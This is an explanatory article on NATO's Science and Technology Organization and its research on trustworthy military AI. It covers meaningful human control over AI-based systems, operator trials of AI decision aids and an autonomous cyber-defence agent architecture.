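# NATO Science and Technology Organization research on trustworthy military AI

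## What the organization is and how it produces research

The NATO Science and Technology Organization (STO) is the research body of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization, the military alliance of 32 European and North American countries. Most of its work consists of joint studies, in which scientists from several member countries research a question together and each country pays for its own people. The STO also runs one laboratory, the Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation (CMRE) in La Spezia, Italy. The *2019 STO Collaborative Programme of Work* already included 44 activities on autonomy and 40 on military decision-making with big data and artificial intelligence (AI).

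Much of that research concerns when soldiers, sailors and commanders should rely on such systems. Trust calibration means matching a person's reliance on a system to how reliable the system is. Suppose a program that finds sea mines in sonar images is right nine times in ten over sand but six times in ten over rock. A crew should rely on it more over sand, because accepting all of its calls over rock could lead to the loss of a ship, while rechecking every image over sand would use up the time the navy bought the program to save. Human-autonomy teaming means arranging work so that people and autonomous systems depend on each other to reach a shared goal. For example, a drone searches an area, a soldier confirms what it has found, and the drone adjusts its search in response.

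### Origins

The STO goes back to the aeronautical engineer Theodore von Kármán. According to *Theodore von Karman and AGARD*, he first proposed a multinational scientific advisory board for NATO, which seemed premature, and then an advisory group for research and development in general, which seemed too broad. The American authorities suggested starting with aeronautics alone. Delegates from all the member countries endorsed that plan at the Pentagon in February 1951, and NATO's standing group approved it in January 1952, as Airforce Technology recounts. The result was the Advisory Group for Aeronautical (later Aerospace) Research and Development, or AGARD. According to NATO (2002), AGARD became the Research and Technology Organization in 1997.

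The laboratory has a separate history, which CMRE's *Annual report 2025* traces to a 1959 anti-submarine warfare research centre that later became the NATO Undersea Research Centre. According to NATO's *Science and Technology Organization* (2023), the allies' decision at the 2010 Lisbon summit to reform NATO's agencies led to the merger of the Research and Technology Organization with the undersea centre. NATO STO dates the present structure to 1 July 2012.

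The STO is still divided into a large network of people employed by other organizations, who mostly meet, compare work and write, and a small laboratory with its own scientists and ships. The two parts therefore produce different kinds of evidence on military AI.

### Governance and committees

The Science and Technology Board directs the organization. Its members are usually the officials who control their countries' defence research budgets. The Board answers to the North Atlantic Council, NATO's highest political body, through the Military Committee and the Conference of National Armaments Directors. The NATO Chief Scientist, currently Steen Søndergaard, chairs the Board and advises NATO's leadership from an office at headquarters in Brussels.

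Two other executive bodies do the daily work. The Collaboration Support Office, in Neuilly-sur-Seine, just outside Paris, organizes meetings, handles the paperwork and publishes the reports of the joint studies. According to NATO STO's *Vacancy notification Staff Officer Capability Coordination Group (Air) 2026* (2026), the programme it supports now has about 460 activities and involves more than 5,000 scientists and engineers. CMRE, the third executive body, operates NATO's two research vessels.

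Standing committees of national experts, each responsible for one field, sit between the Board and the researchers. Until mid-2026 most of them were called panels. The two most relevant to trustworthy AI were Human Factors and Medicine (HFM) and Information Systems Technology (IST). Others covered vehicles, sensors, systems integration and operational analysis, and a separate group covered modelling and simulation. In 2024 the Board added a panel on Technology and Science Incubation, which NATO STO's *2024 Highlights* describe as starting work in 2025 with quantum technology as one of its two themes. Its newer studies deal with quantum technology and biotechnology, so AI has stayed with the older committees.

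On 1 July 2026 the STO reorganized its committees. Vojenský technický ústav (2026), the state institute that coordinates Czech participation, lists nine, most with new names and changed research priorities, and notes that the word "panel" is no longer used. The information systems work now belongs to a committee for command, control, communications, computing, cyber and information, and the HFM work to one for human systems, performance and medicine. Studies keep their old prefixes, so a group that starts in September 2026 can still have an IST number. NATO STO's *Vacancy notification Executive Officer Kinetic Effects (KIE) 2026* (2026), which advertises a post with one of the new committees, still refers to eight committees.

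The reorganization also created Capability Coordination Groups, one for each military domain, to connect researchers with the people who plan and develop equipment. Their staff officers review new study proposals for military relevance and report urgent gaps to the committees. The Collaboration Support Office got a new head on the same day. Nordic Defence Sector's *New chief at NATO's research organisation STO* reports that Patrick Aufort, a French major general who had directed France's Defence Innovation Agency, began a three-year term.

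### The life of a study

The idea for a study can come from a government, a single researcher, a committee member or a NATO body. NATO STO's *Collaborative Programme of Work 2024* (2024) describes the next steps. At least four nations must support the idea. If it is unclear whether the idea is feasible, the panel sets up an exploratory team to run a pilot and decide whether a larger study makes sense. A mature idea can skip this step. Panels meet twice a year for two to five days, and each nation on the panel indicates at these meetings whether it is willing to take part and commit resources.

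The proposers then write a Technical Activity Proposal, which the panel must endorse unanimously. Full studies then go to the Board under a silence procedure and become official if no member objects within two weeks. A research task group usually carries out the study. It is named by panel and number, as in HFM-330, the group on human control of AI-based systems. A task group can run for up to three years, can include field trials or technology demonstrations, and normally ends in a technical report. The STO also holds symposia, specialists' meetings and workshops, which produce volumes of proceedings. Papers in these volumes give their authors' own views, while a task group's members have to agree on its report.

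NATO STO's *Secure Underwater Communications for Heterogeneous Network-enabled Operations* (2019), a proposal form, names the United Kingdom as lead nation and a scientist at the British defence laboratory Dstl as team leader, and schedules a task group from July 2019 to July 2022. The study, by then numbered IST-174, appears in the *2024 Highlights*, five years after its planned start. Such a delay may do little harm in underwater acoustics, but it matters more in AI because the software a group tests in its first year can be several generations old by the time anyone reads the report. Findings about how people behave around automation should stay useful longer than findings about what a particular model can do.

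### Who pays and who may read the results

Three budgets support the STO's work. CMRE gets its money from customers, mostly other parts of NATO. The Chief Scientist has a budget for advice and analysis. Nations pay for the joint studies, mostly by contributing their employees' time, so a researcher who joins a task group gets no grant. Vojenský technický ústav tells Czech scientists that taking part is free, that NATO covers their costs only in exceptional cases, and that the defence ministry may help academics with travel when the topic fits its priorities.

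A task group consists of people whose employers were willing to spare them, and its experiments use the operators, simulators and vehicles those employers have available. A question does not get a study unless at least four governments are willing to fund it.

Access to the results varies. NATO's labels include, from least to most restrictive, public release, NATO Unclassified, Restricted, Confidential and Secret. NATO Unclassified material is for official use and is not automatically released to the public. Of the 97 new or proposed activities in the Czech institute's list of August 2026, 18 are labelled public, 69 are NATO Unclassified and 10 are Restricted or Secret. Among the AI activities, the task group on explainable AI and a specialist team on certifying autonomous systems are public, while a meeting on AI vulnerabilities and lessons for trustworthy AI and an exploratory team on rules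 of engagement for AI-powered systems are not. The label applies to the activity, and a group may still clear a report for release, but outsiders are more likely to see research on explainable AI than on AI vulnerabilities.

### NATO's principles for AI and the bodies around the STO

NATO defence ministers adopted the alliance's first AI strategy in October 2021. It contains six Principles of Responsible Use, which apply to AI in defence:

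- Lawfulness: members develop and use AI in accordance with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law where these apply.
- Responsibility and accountability: people exercise judgement and care, and it is clear which human being answers for the outcome.
- Explainability and traceability: the relevant people can understand an application well enough, and can review its sources, methods and procedures.
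- Reliability: each application has explicit, well-defined uses, and its owners test its safety, security and robustness within those uses for as long as it is in service.
- Governability: people can interact properly with the system, detect unintended consequences, and disengage it or switch it off when it misbehaves.
- Bias mitigation: developers and users take active steps to reduce unintended bias in applications and in data.

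The principles do not specify how much understanding is enough for an operator with ten seconds to decide, or how many trials are needed to establish that a classifier is robust in waters where nobody has tested it. These are research questions, and the STO's role is to study them.

In October 2022 the ministers set up a Data and AI Review Board, with members from the allied nations, to put the principles into practice. In 2023 the board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI, so that companies and institutions could check their projects against international law and NATO's values. The revised AI strategy of July 2024 kept the six principles, took account of generative AI, and called for an alliance-wide arrangement for test, evaluation, verification and validation, which check whether a system meets its specification and suits its intended use.

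The STO supplied some of the material for that revision. In March 2024 the Chief Scientist gave NATO's Innovation Board a discussion paper on human-centred design for AI-assisted technologies, which NATO STO counts as part of the evidence base for the new strategy. More evidence may come from a task group on establishing and accelerating trust in complex autonomous and AI systems, planned for 2025 to 2028 and listed by the Turkish Ministry of National Defence as SCI-369. The STO can offer evidence and advice, but it cannot amend the principles, decide what the certification standard requires, approve a weapon for service or tell a member's armed forces how to use one. NATO's political bodies make the alliance's policy, and the nations decide about their own forces.

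Several other bodies are easily confused with the STO. Allied Command Transformation is the military command that develops NATO's future ways of fighting. It also runs a science programme and pays for much of CMRE's work. Its *Scaling Innovation Across the Alliance* (2026) describes the command's repeating cycle of experiments, in which military users try out new technology. DIANA, the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic, supports companies, and EDR Magazine's *NATO Defence Innovation Accelerator announces largest-ever cohort of 150 innovators* (2025) reports that it chose 150 of them from 24 countries for 2026. The NATO Communications and Information Agency provides the alliance's secure communications and information systems. National laboratories such as Dstl and the Swedish Defence Research Agency employ many of the scientists who staff STO studies, and do far more research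 at home than they bring to NATO.

### Forecasts

The Chief Scientist's office also looks ahead, mainly through its Science and Technology Trends report, which covers a twenty-year period. The 2025 to 2045 edition describes six broad trends, including a race for superiority in AI and quantum technology. Experts under 35 helped prepare it at a workshop in May 2024, where they worked through scenarios, surveys and foresight exercises. This is a reasonable way to collect informed opinion, but it does not measure what AI can do, and twenty years is a very long horizon for a field that has changed so much in the past two years.

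Shorter products deal with AI more directly. Von Kármán Horizon Scanning studies are quick analyses for senior leaders, and NATO STO's activities include one on AI. A 2022 Chief Scientist's review covered AI research from 2010 to 2021.

The Disruptive Technology Assessment Game is a table-top wargame in which military officers form opposing teams and first plan an operation with familiar forces. The organizers then hand out cards, each describing a system that a new technology might make possible. The teams choose cards, revise their plans and play them against each other while analysts record what they chose and how the other side responded. The game is cheap and draws on military judgement before anyone has built the systems. Its weakness for questions of trust is that the cards stipulate what each system does. A session with AI cards can therefore show what officers would do with a dependable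 system, but not whether the system would be dependable.

### Strengths and weaknesses of the model

The most concrete criticism of the STO concerns data sharing. *Parallel Progress, Divergent Systems*, the NATO Association of Canada's analysis of the STO's 2025 highlights, cites the organization's admission that data sharing in the joint programme remains "largely limited to individual Research Task Groups". There is no standard way to pass data between groups or nations, although the STO is building a sharing hub to fix this. Laryssa McGlashon, the junior research fellow who wrote the analysis, adds that differing security classifications and commercial secrecy keep allies from pooling datasets or auditing systems jointly, and concludes that NATO is fielding autonomous systems faster than it secures the data and documentation to make them dependable. That conclusion deserves some caution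 because it is inferred from an annual brochure. The point about data sharing is stronger because the STO concedes it. It bears directly on trustworthy AI because a group that cannot obtain another's test data cannot check the other's result or find out whether a classifier trained in one navy's waters works in another's.

Because a panel must approve proposals unanimously, any nation on it can stop one. This gives people proposing a contentious study, such as one on autonomous weapons, a reason to word the proposal mildly. A finished report has the authority of the experts who wrote it, but it does not state NATO policy, and no member has to act on it.

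The first argument for this model is that pooling research multiplies each nation's investment, as NATO STO claims in its 2024 programme of work. STO runs the programme and gives no figure to support the claim, but the reasoning is easy to follow. If ten countries each contribute an equal share of a study and each can use all of it, every one of them gets ten times what it put in, provided that it wanted the whole study. Because funding is voluntary, a study also needs four governments that want the answer enough to assign people to it. The participants bring access to serving operators, military simulators and warships, which university researchers rarely have. CMRE's dependence on customers pulls the laboratory towards what naval commands want this year, but it also means that a customer with a fleet is waiting for the result.

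## What expert groups concluded about human control of military AI

A series of studies under the HFM panel examined what people need to keep meaningful human control over an AI system, a question that NATO's principles leave open. An exploratory team, HFM-ET-178, was at work by October 2019. A workshop in Berlin (HFM-322) followed in October 2021, and then a research task group (HFM-330), which published its report in December 2025. A symposium on information warfare (HFM-377) met in Amsterdam in 2024. The studies mainly produced definitions, models and lists of methods, which rest on the participants' judgement.

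### What the term means

The campaign group Article 36 popularized the phrase "meaningful human control" in the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) think its vagueness helped it spread, because governments could discuss it without first agreeing where automation ends and autonomy begins. But in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish of the British laboratory Dstl cite the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik's complaint that the term is too ambiguous, and has too little unifying theory behind it, to work well in treaties or policy.

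*Applying team design patterns to achieve meaningful human control* (van Diggelen, 2019) illustrates the military problem with a case in which small craft are moving towards a warship. Some are probably fishing boats, others are probably fast attack boats, and an object in the air is probably a drone. The crew has little time and too much information, and the enemy may be trying to mislead them. Some people conclude that such a battle is too fast for human involvement, so the ship needs autonomous AI. Others conclude that people must control each attack, and that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons can guarantee this.

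HFM-ET-178, which drew on American, Dutch, British, German and Swedish laboratories, treated control as a matter of degree. It identified six dimensions:

- Freedom of choice: how many of the possible courses of action the person can really choose.
- Ability to affect the system: how far the person can change its behaviour, either live or by setting limits in advance.
- Time: whether the person has long enough to take in the information, decide and act.
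- Understanding of the situation: whether the person's picture of events is accurate enough for an informed choice.
- Understanding of the system: whether the person knows what state it is in, how good its information is and why it recommends what it does.
- Prediction: how well the person can foresee what the system will do in different circumstances.

A system can do well on some of these and badly on others. For example, an officer may be free to veto any missile launch but have only two seconds to do it. Delegates at the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons discuss this as "nominal human control". The officer's presence satisfies a policy, and the officer may take the blame for something they could not have changed.

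HFM-330 then adopted a working definition under which people have control if they can make informed choices early enough to influence an AI-based system, whether to bring about an effect they want or to prevent one they do not want. The definition of meaningful human control in Van Diggelen's 2019 slides opens with nearly the same words, so the task group seems to have started from this definition rather than reached it through its research.

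The definition is fairly easy to meet, since a person can influence a system without deciding what it does. It also leaves out responsibility, whereas in the general usage that Heijnen (2024) describes, people must remain both in control of military AI and morally responsible for it. An earlier paper by Boardman and Butcher distinguishes meaningful control, which serves law and ethics, from effective control, which serves military performance. The two often go together, because a crew that understands its weapon will fight better and make fewer unlawful mistakes. They conflict in the swarm attack, where a faster automatic defence might save the ship without anyone having decided to sink a particular boat.

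### The disagreement in Berlin

At the HFM-322 workshop, twelve core members and more than twenty invited experts discussed six themes. The speakers disagreed about whether there was anything to design for.

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, held that there is no meaningful human control at the tactical level, where crews engage individual targets. She wanted authorities to certify the human and machine together. On this view, requiring an operator to approve each shot is a formality if the operator does not have time to judge the target. It would be better to test the crew with the weapon beforehand, and to field them only if they perform well enough together.

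Daniele Amoroso, a professor of international law, treated control as a legal and moral norm. He sorted the possible constraints on weapons into denied, boxed and supervised autonomy. Denied autonomy means that the machine may not perform a given function, such as choosing a target. Under boxed autonomy, it may act alone only within limits that people have set on place, time and target type. Under supervised autonomy, it acts while a person watches and can stop it.

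Cummings is concerned with what people can do and Amoroso with what they owe to those they might kill, so their positions conflict less than they seem to. If both are right, the law sometimes demands a judgement that no operator can make, and the weapon should not be used in those situations. The main dispute is whether a good enough test record could replace that judgement. Certification can establish that a crew hits the wrong target less often with the weapon than without it. But someone who thinks a person must decide on each attack will not accept an error rate, however low, as a substitute.

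Christopher Miller, who evaluated the workshop, saw little in the design discussion that was new to AI. The history recounted by Tsamados and Taddeo (2024) supports him, since researchers were studying automation in air defence and unmanned vehicles before the United States issued its 2012 policy on autonomous weapons. Designers can therefore borrow from decades of work on pilots and control rooms, though that work may be less useful if recent AI differs from an autopilot in ways that matter for control.

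### What HFM-330 proposed

The task group's report, NATO STO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (2025), classifies control along three dimensions.

Humans can control a military AI system in real time or in advance. A soldier who steers a robot by video link controls it in real time, while one who draws its permitted area on a map before it leaves exercises prior control. One person may hold all the control, or it may be distributed among a programmer, a commander and an operator, none of whom could determine the outcome alone. Control can also be direct, such as an order to stop, or indirect, such as a rule of engagement that shapes which orders people give.

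Continuous human supervision often fails. Boardman and McNeish give four reasons: an enemy may jam communications, the weapon may have to react faster than people can, there may be more machines than supervisors, or the information may be too complex to follow. In such cases, prior or indirect control may be the only kind possible. People must then work out before the mission what legal and moral problems could arise, which is harder than judging a case as it happens.

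The group also distinguishes between planning and search algorithms, deep learning, generative AI, and systems that distribute AI over several machines. An engineer can usually trace a route planner's choice to its rules and map, but can't trace a deep-learning classifier's output in this way. Operators therefore have to rely on experience and test results to predict what the classifier will do.

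HFM-330 lists 17 candidate methods. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*, they include design guidelines, metrics for situational awareness, and organizational training. A design guideline might require that a target display always show how old its information is. Researchers commonly measure situational awareness by freezing a simulation, blanking the screens, and asking the operator where things are and what will happen next. Organizational training would cover both the commander who sends out a system and the operator who runs it.

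Related papers give further examples, such as Van Diggelen's team design patterns, which are reusable descriptions of how people and machines divide a task and when one hands over to the other. Boardman and McNeish mention advance control directives, in which people record before a mission what a machine should do when they may be unable to instruct it.

The group connects its methods through a "holistic bow-tie model", described in the handbook chapter *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024). The model has individual, system, organizational and societal levels. On the warship, the individual level would include the officer's training and workload, and the system level would include the display, the software's limits and the abort function. The organization decides how many people stand watch and who may authorize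 fire, and society sets the law and policy under which the navy buys the weapon. Thinking in levels helps people notice when a decision at one level cancels a safeguard at another. For example, if the navy cuts the watch from three people to one, that person may not have time to press the abort button.

HFM-330 also relates control to NATO's six principles. The overlap is clearest for governability, which requires that people can intervene, and for explainability, which corresponds to understanding the system. Responsibility also needs control, since it is hard to hold people answerable for outcomes they could not have changed. But control does not guarantee that the other principles are met. A commander in full control of a weapon can still order an unlawful strike, and operators may share the bias of the software they are supposed to correct.

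### An armed robot in a tunnel

One of HFM-330's scenarios involves an armed ground robot in a tunnel. This is useful because rock and earth block radio signals, so the operator may lose contact just when the robot meets someone. For example, a patrol might want to search a tunnel that enemy fighters have used and where civilians may be sheltering.

Officials make the earliest decision years before, when they write the robot's specification. They can require that whenever the robot loses contact, it holds fire and drives back to the last point where it had a signal. Without that requirement, the manufacturer chooses what the robot does by default, and the patrol may not know what that is. Testers then have to find out how well the robot recognizes people in darkness and dust, and lawyers review whether forces can use it lawfully.

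Before the mission, the commander decides whether the robot should carry a loaded weapon. If civilians may be inside, the commander can lock the weapon and use the robot only to observe, which Amoroso calls denied autonomy. The commander can also limit the robot to one branch of the tunnel for twenty minutes. Training is the method that matters here, because a commander who does not know how often the robot mistakes a shovel for a rifle cannot choose sensible limits.

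Inside, the operator drives by video. A well-designed display warns the operator that the signal is weakening while there is still time to choose between turning back and going on. If the display goes blank without warning, the operator loses that choice.

The robot now marks a figure as an armed man. If the link works, the operator needs the image, some indication of the software's confidence, and time. The robot can provide time because nobody is on board, so it can wait, retreat or be shot, and the worst loss is a machine. Armed forces can therefore keep human control in the tunnel by accepting that they will lose some robots. The warship does not have this option because its crew is on board.

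If the link fails at that moment, the robot's actions depend on the earlier decisions. Under the hold-fire rule, the robot backs away, and the fighter may escape. If the commander had authorized it to fire on anyone carrying a weapon in that branch, it would shoot based on its own classification. HFM-330's definition could cover both cases, since in both a person made a timely choice that influenced the result. Whether that choice was informed depends on how well the commander could foresee who would be there and how the robot would classify them. After the mission, the unit can review the recordings and report errors, which may improve the next mission but can't undo injuries from this one.

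### Can anyone measure it?

Some of the six dimensions are easy to measure. A researcher can time how long an operator has to act, or ask the operator what the robot will do next and compare the answer with what happens. Combining the results is harder. Averaging them makes little sense, because the officer with two seconds to veto a launch does not gain control by understanding the missile perfectly. Within a single decision, the weakest dimension seems to limit overall control. Over a whole mission, however, people can make up for a lack of real-time control by setting good limits beforehand, as in the tunnel, though nobody has shown how much those limits can compensate.

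The HFM-330 group concluded that control belongs to a complex system of people, technology and institutions, and that it takes different measures at different phases of an AI system's life. The group also found no universal solution. This view is plausible, but it makes a claim to have control hard to refute. Boardman and McNeish describe a framework by Verdiesen, de Sio and Dignum that at least makes gaps visible. It divides control into three layers (governance, socio-technical and engineering) and three periods (before, during and after deployment). An auditor can check whether each of the nine resulting cells contains something, such as a legal review or an analysis of past failures. But a full grid proves only that the activities took place, since a navy could complete all of them and still give its officer only two seconds to decide.

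Participants in HFM-377 asked for robust metrics of meaningful human control. One HFM-377 paper, *Team Metrics* (2024), deals with several people controlling several drones and calls for measures of teaming, coordination and readiness across the whole group. Outside NATO, *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) offers a framework meant for any autonomous system, whatever its technology.

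By contrast, Boardman and McNeish write of "context appropriate" human involvement. This wording is useful because a mine-hunting drone and an armed robot need different safeguards, and a single rule would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. But the phrase gives no standard for what is appropriate. "Involvement" is also weaker than "control", since the officer in the example of nominal control is involved. Boardman and McNeish would presumably reply that the six dimensions and the lifecycle measures supply the missing content. They also quote British policy, which allows the level of control to vary but treats the ability to exercise human judgement over outcomes as essential. That policy sets a minimum but doesn't tell designers how to determine when a system has reached it.

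Agreement among these works is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the same people wrote many of them. Boardman co-wrote the paper that sets out the six dimensions, the chapter on the bow-tie model and the paper on context appropriate involvement, and van Diggelen also co-wrote the chapter. Experts can create a shared vocabulary by agreeing on it, and their experience is a good reason to test the methods they recommend. But their agreement cannot show whether a method makes operators catch more errors.

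### Supervision, teaming and foundation models

Foundation models are the hardest test of Miller's remark. These are AI models trained on very large datasets for general use, such as the language models behind chatbots. Tsamados and Taddeo compare two ways of controlling them: supervision, in which a person monitors a system and steps in when needed, and human-machine teaming.

They find human supervision inadequate for foundation models. A supervisor has to recognize when something has gone wrong, which is feasible when a machine does one job and its failures are obvious. A foundation model can do many jobs, may give different answers to the same question, and can be wrong in fluent, convincing prose. Of HFM-ET-178's six dimensions, the two most affected are understanding the system and predicting its behavior. More time helps only if the supervisor can use it to check the answer against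 other information.

Tsamados and Taddeo prefer to see control as the product of collaboration among several human and artificial agents, which is closer to teaming. This describes the work better, since a staff officer who drafts a plan with a language model questions it, corrects it and takes up its suggestions. But the word "team" implies members who share a goal, know roughly what the others will do and answer for their own part. A language model cannot be court-martialed, and an officer who regards it as a colleague may give it the trust that human colleagues have earned. Boardman and McNeish use "teaming" in a narrower sense, to mean that designers divide functions between people and machines to meet legal and operational aims. This avoids the problem of responsibility but loses much of the metaphor's appeal.

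For foundation models, the expert groups propose spreading control over the whole lifecycle, from regulation and training data to renewed checks whenever someone connects the system to others. This works best where people can set a physical limit, such as a weapon lock that prevents a robot from firing whatever model drives it. A planning assistant has no comparable lock, because it acts through the person who reads its advice. Limits on its data and uses help somewhat, but the reader still has to judge the plan.

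### Information warfare

The HFM-377 symposium, which drew 180 participants from 28 countries, examined warfare that consists of influencing what people believe. Its executive summary, in NATO STO's *Meaningful Human Control in Information Warfare*, presents the speed and complexity of modern war as the real challenge, rather than the feared "killer robots". It recommends testing AI systems repeatedly in operational settings, with users, engineers and scientists working together from the start.

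The most contentious passage calls for a proactive approach to cognitive warfare in which the effects of influence operations "take precedence over the truthfulness of information". This could be advice to analysts, since an enemy campaign can do harm with true but selective stories, which a team that only checks facts will miss. The next recommendation, that nations secure access to social media data to discover influence operations, fits this reading. But the passage could also mean that NATO's own operations should put effect before truth. That would be a much larger step, because an alliance that deceives the public deprives its own citizens of the accurate information they need to make informed choices. It is unclear from the summary which meaning the participants intended, and the 180 people at the symposium did not vote on the passage.

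The STO has pursued cognitive warfare further in HFM-361 and in the *NATO Chief Scientist Research Report on Cognitive Warfare*, released in December 2025. The abstract, reprinted in Small Wars Journal's *Cognitive Warfare* (2026), describes the subject as the shaping of human behaviour through cognitive effects made possible by technology and other means. In *Cognitive Warfare 2026*, James Giordano welcomes the report and insists that cognitive warfare is more than psychological operations with better tools. He is not an independent judge of the programme, because he worked on NATO's first studies of the subject from 2018.

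Enemy deception mainly affects one dimension of human control, understanding the situation. Most of the HFM-330 methods protect the operator against the machine's errors or overload. An enemy who plants false reports attacks the operator's judgement directly, and can do so even when the AI works as designed. In the tunnel, a false tip that all civilians have left could lead the commander to unlock the weapon. That decision would be uninformed even though the commander had time, a free choice and a robot that obeyed its limits.

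## What tests with military operators found

The methods HFM-330 proposed for human control depend on how people behave, such as whether a warning on a display makes an operator look again. STO groups and their partners have tried AI tools with military users, mostly in exercises and wargames. The conditions were realistic, but few of these events were set up to show what difference the AI made.

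### From one vehicle to several

The HFM panel came to the subject through uninhabited vehicles. HFM-078 studied how people operate them, HFM-170 studied how one operator supervises several systems, and HFM-247 studied human-autonomy teaming. Supervision led to teaming because several drones can need the operator at once. If each drone needs one minute of attention in every ten, one operator could supervise ten drones only if no two needed help in the same minute. In practice, some drones will have to act alone while they wait, and the operator must judge which ones can do so safely.

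*Human-Autonomy Teaming*, NASA's technical update for HFM-247, proposes automation that communicates with operators in terms of goals and shows the reasoning behind its recommendations. The aim is to calibrate trust, so that operators supervise the automation more closely when they need to. For example, a drone might recommend a route and explain that it avoids a known radar. An operator who has just heard that the radar has moved can then reject the route, but would have no reason to doubt it if the drone showed only a line on a map. The explanation helps only if the operator has time to read it and knows enough to find fault with it.

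Supervision by a team adds a further difficulty, because two operators who each trust the drones to the right degree can still leave a drone unwatched if each thinks the other is watching it. *Team Metrics* argues for monitoring whether drone teams keep adequate oversight of their automation, as well as whether they work efficiently.

A cheaper approach is to ask people what they would trust. *Exploring trust in unmanned systems with the Maritime Unmanned System Trust Game* describes a game that records players' beliefs and attitudes about using unmanned systems at sea and relates them to factors such as workload, earlier experience and false alarms. The answers can help researchers choose what to test. But sailors who say that false alarms would put them off can't predict how many it would take before they started to ignore real alarms.

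### ANTICIPE at Steadfast Jupiter

Commanders list the facts they will need for coming decisions, which NATO calls critical information requirements. ANTICIPE is an AI tool that helps their staff search incoming reports for those facts. In *AI in support of complex decision-making* (2019), the retired lieutenant general Gilles Desclaux shows how the tool links each requirement to triggers and cues. If the commander needs to know whether the enemy will cross a river, a trigger might be the arrival of bridging equipment, and a cue might be a satellite image of the vehicles that carry it. The tool extracts critical information from incoming data, and staff can use its wargaming function to think through their options.

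How well the tool works depends heavily on choosing the right cues. If the enemy crosses in small boats and nobody has listed boats as a cue, the tool may report nothing. Staff might notice the boats if they still read the raw reports, but the tool is meant to reduce how many of those they read.

The ANTICIPE tool began in IST-157, a group on human considerations in AI for command and control. The NATO Command and Control Centre of Excellence (C2COE) had worked with the group since 2017 and planned to test the tool in a Steadfast Jupiter-Jaguar exercise in 2020, but the pandemic and then the war in Ukraine prevented the trial. A successor group, IST-192, ran it at Steadfast Jupiter in October 2023, as one of seven experiments that NATO Allied Command Transformation (2023) planned for the exercise.

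Steadfast Jupiter simulated a war of collective defence and had 7,000 players. The exercise was classified NATO Secret, so ANTICIPE first had to pass security accreditation. A "Shadow HQ" then used ANTICIPE for two weeks, supervised by the IST-192 team. The researchers studied how the tool affected trust, situation awareness, the integration of people and systems, and operators' workload, as well as the user experience and the possible effects on a headquarters' daily routine.

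NATO STO reports that the trial raised ANTICIPE from level 4 to level 6 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, roughly from a laboratory test to a demonstration in realistic conditions. It concedes that the live performance was "not perfect". Its summary does not include the number of people who worked in the Shadow HQ or any scores for trust, awareness or workload. The figure of 7,000 players covers the whole exercise. NATO STO calls the project a clear success, citing the interest of visiting generals and admirals. That interest may lead to further trials, but it is not evidence that the tool helped anyone make decisions.

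Even without a control group, a trial like this can show that the software runs on a classified network, that staff can learn to use it, and where it breaks down. It can't show that ANTICIPE improved decisions, because nobody knows what the same staff would have decided without it. If they reported less strain in the second week, the tool may have helped, but they may also have got used to the exercise.

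If the main headquarters was handling the same events without the tool, researchers could have compared it with the Shadow HQ by giving both staffs the same situational awareness test at the same moments. This would still be only a partial comparison, because it would cover just two staffs and one might be more experienced. Randomly assigning the tool to some of several small staffs would allow a better comparison, but would be harder to fit into a major exercise.

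NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Human Considerations in Artificial Intelligence for Command and Control* (2023), the fact sheet for the trial, lists evaluating how the tool "allows high velocity Decision-Making" as one aim. This wording assumes that the tool allows fast decisions, which is part of what the trial had to establish. Speed is also a poor measure by itself, because a staff that trusts a wrong picture of the battle will also decide quickly.

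### A wargame with and without a chatbot

Another STO group, SAS-172, develops tools for operations that combine land, sea, air, cyber and space forces. The Mountain Warfare Centre of Excellence's *Multidomain Operations Wargame Supported by Generative AI* describes a test of the group's chatbot in Slovenia in September 2025. On the first day, participants played a historical battle once without the chatbot and once with it. On the second day, they did the same with mountain troops in place of ordinary infantry. On the third, they tried to add the other domains, but not all of them fitted into a manual game. The organizers judged each round by the speed and quality of decisions and by whether the players met the victory conditions.

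According to the Centre's initial findings, AI support significantly improved the outcome of the campaign. It could also speed up analysis of the situation and improve the structure of the commander's intent, the statement of what an operation should achieve. Models tailored to mountain warfare gave more relevant advice than general ones. The Centre publishes no scores, so it is unclear whether "significantly" refers to a statistical test or an impression.

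This design improves on the ANTICIPE trial because it has a baseline. But players get better at a battle with practice. If they played first without the chatbot, as the Centre's list of rounds suggests, they already knew the ground and the likely enemy moves when they could ask for advice. The organizers could separate the effect of practice from that of AI support by having half the groups start with the chatbot. Using a historical battle is another problem because a language model may have learned from accounts of it which moves worked. An invented scenario would avoid this.

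### The autonomous cyber-defence agent

The IST-152 group worked on software that would act with much less human involvement. According to *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware* (2019), scientists from 11 countries took part between 2016 and 2019. They designed an Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA), a program that would run on the computers of a vehicle, ship or drone and fight malicious software there.

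Kott, Théron and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*, start from a vehicle that an enemy has already infected. Jamming or radio silence may cut it off from experts at headquarters, and its crew has neither the skill nor the time to fight malware. The agent therefore has to do most of the work alone. Its reference architecture, a common plan that different countries could build to, has five main functions:

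1. Sensing and identifying the state of the world. The agent collects data about the vehicle's computers and about itself, and compares them with patterns it has learned. If it finds an anomaly or a risk, it starts planning.
2. Planning and selecting actions. It searches its repertoire for responses to the problem, checks them against its goals and the technical constraints, removes steps that don't fit, and adds precautions.
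3. Executing actions. It carries out the plan in order, checks that each step took place and had the intended effect, and adjusts the plan if not.
4. Collaborating and negotiating. When it can't reach a usable conclusion alone, it exchanges information with other agents, a command centre or a human operator.
5. Learning. It compares results with goals and updates its knowledge.

Kott and colleagues give the example of a parked vehicle that picks up malware from maintenance equipment. The malware enters the vehicle management system and scans the network for the battle management system. An agent detects the unexpected scan and warns the agents on the other systems. The malware then enters the battle management system and changes a configuration file. The agent there detects that the change was made outside scheduled maintenance or without authorization. When the malware moves on to the radios,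 the agent guarding them has already received the warning and blocks any configuration change that lacks special privileges. The agents isolate their systems, start recovery and alert the maintenance team.

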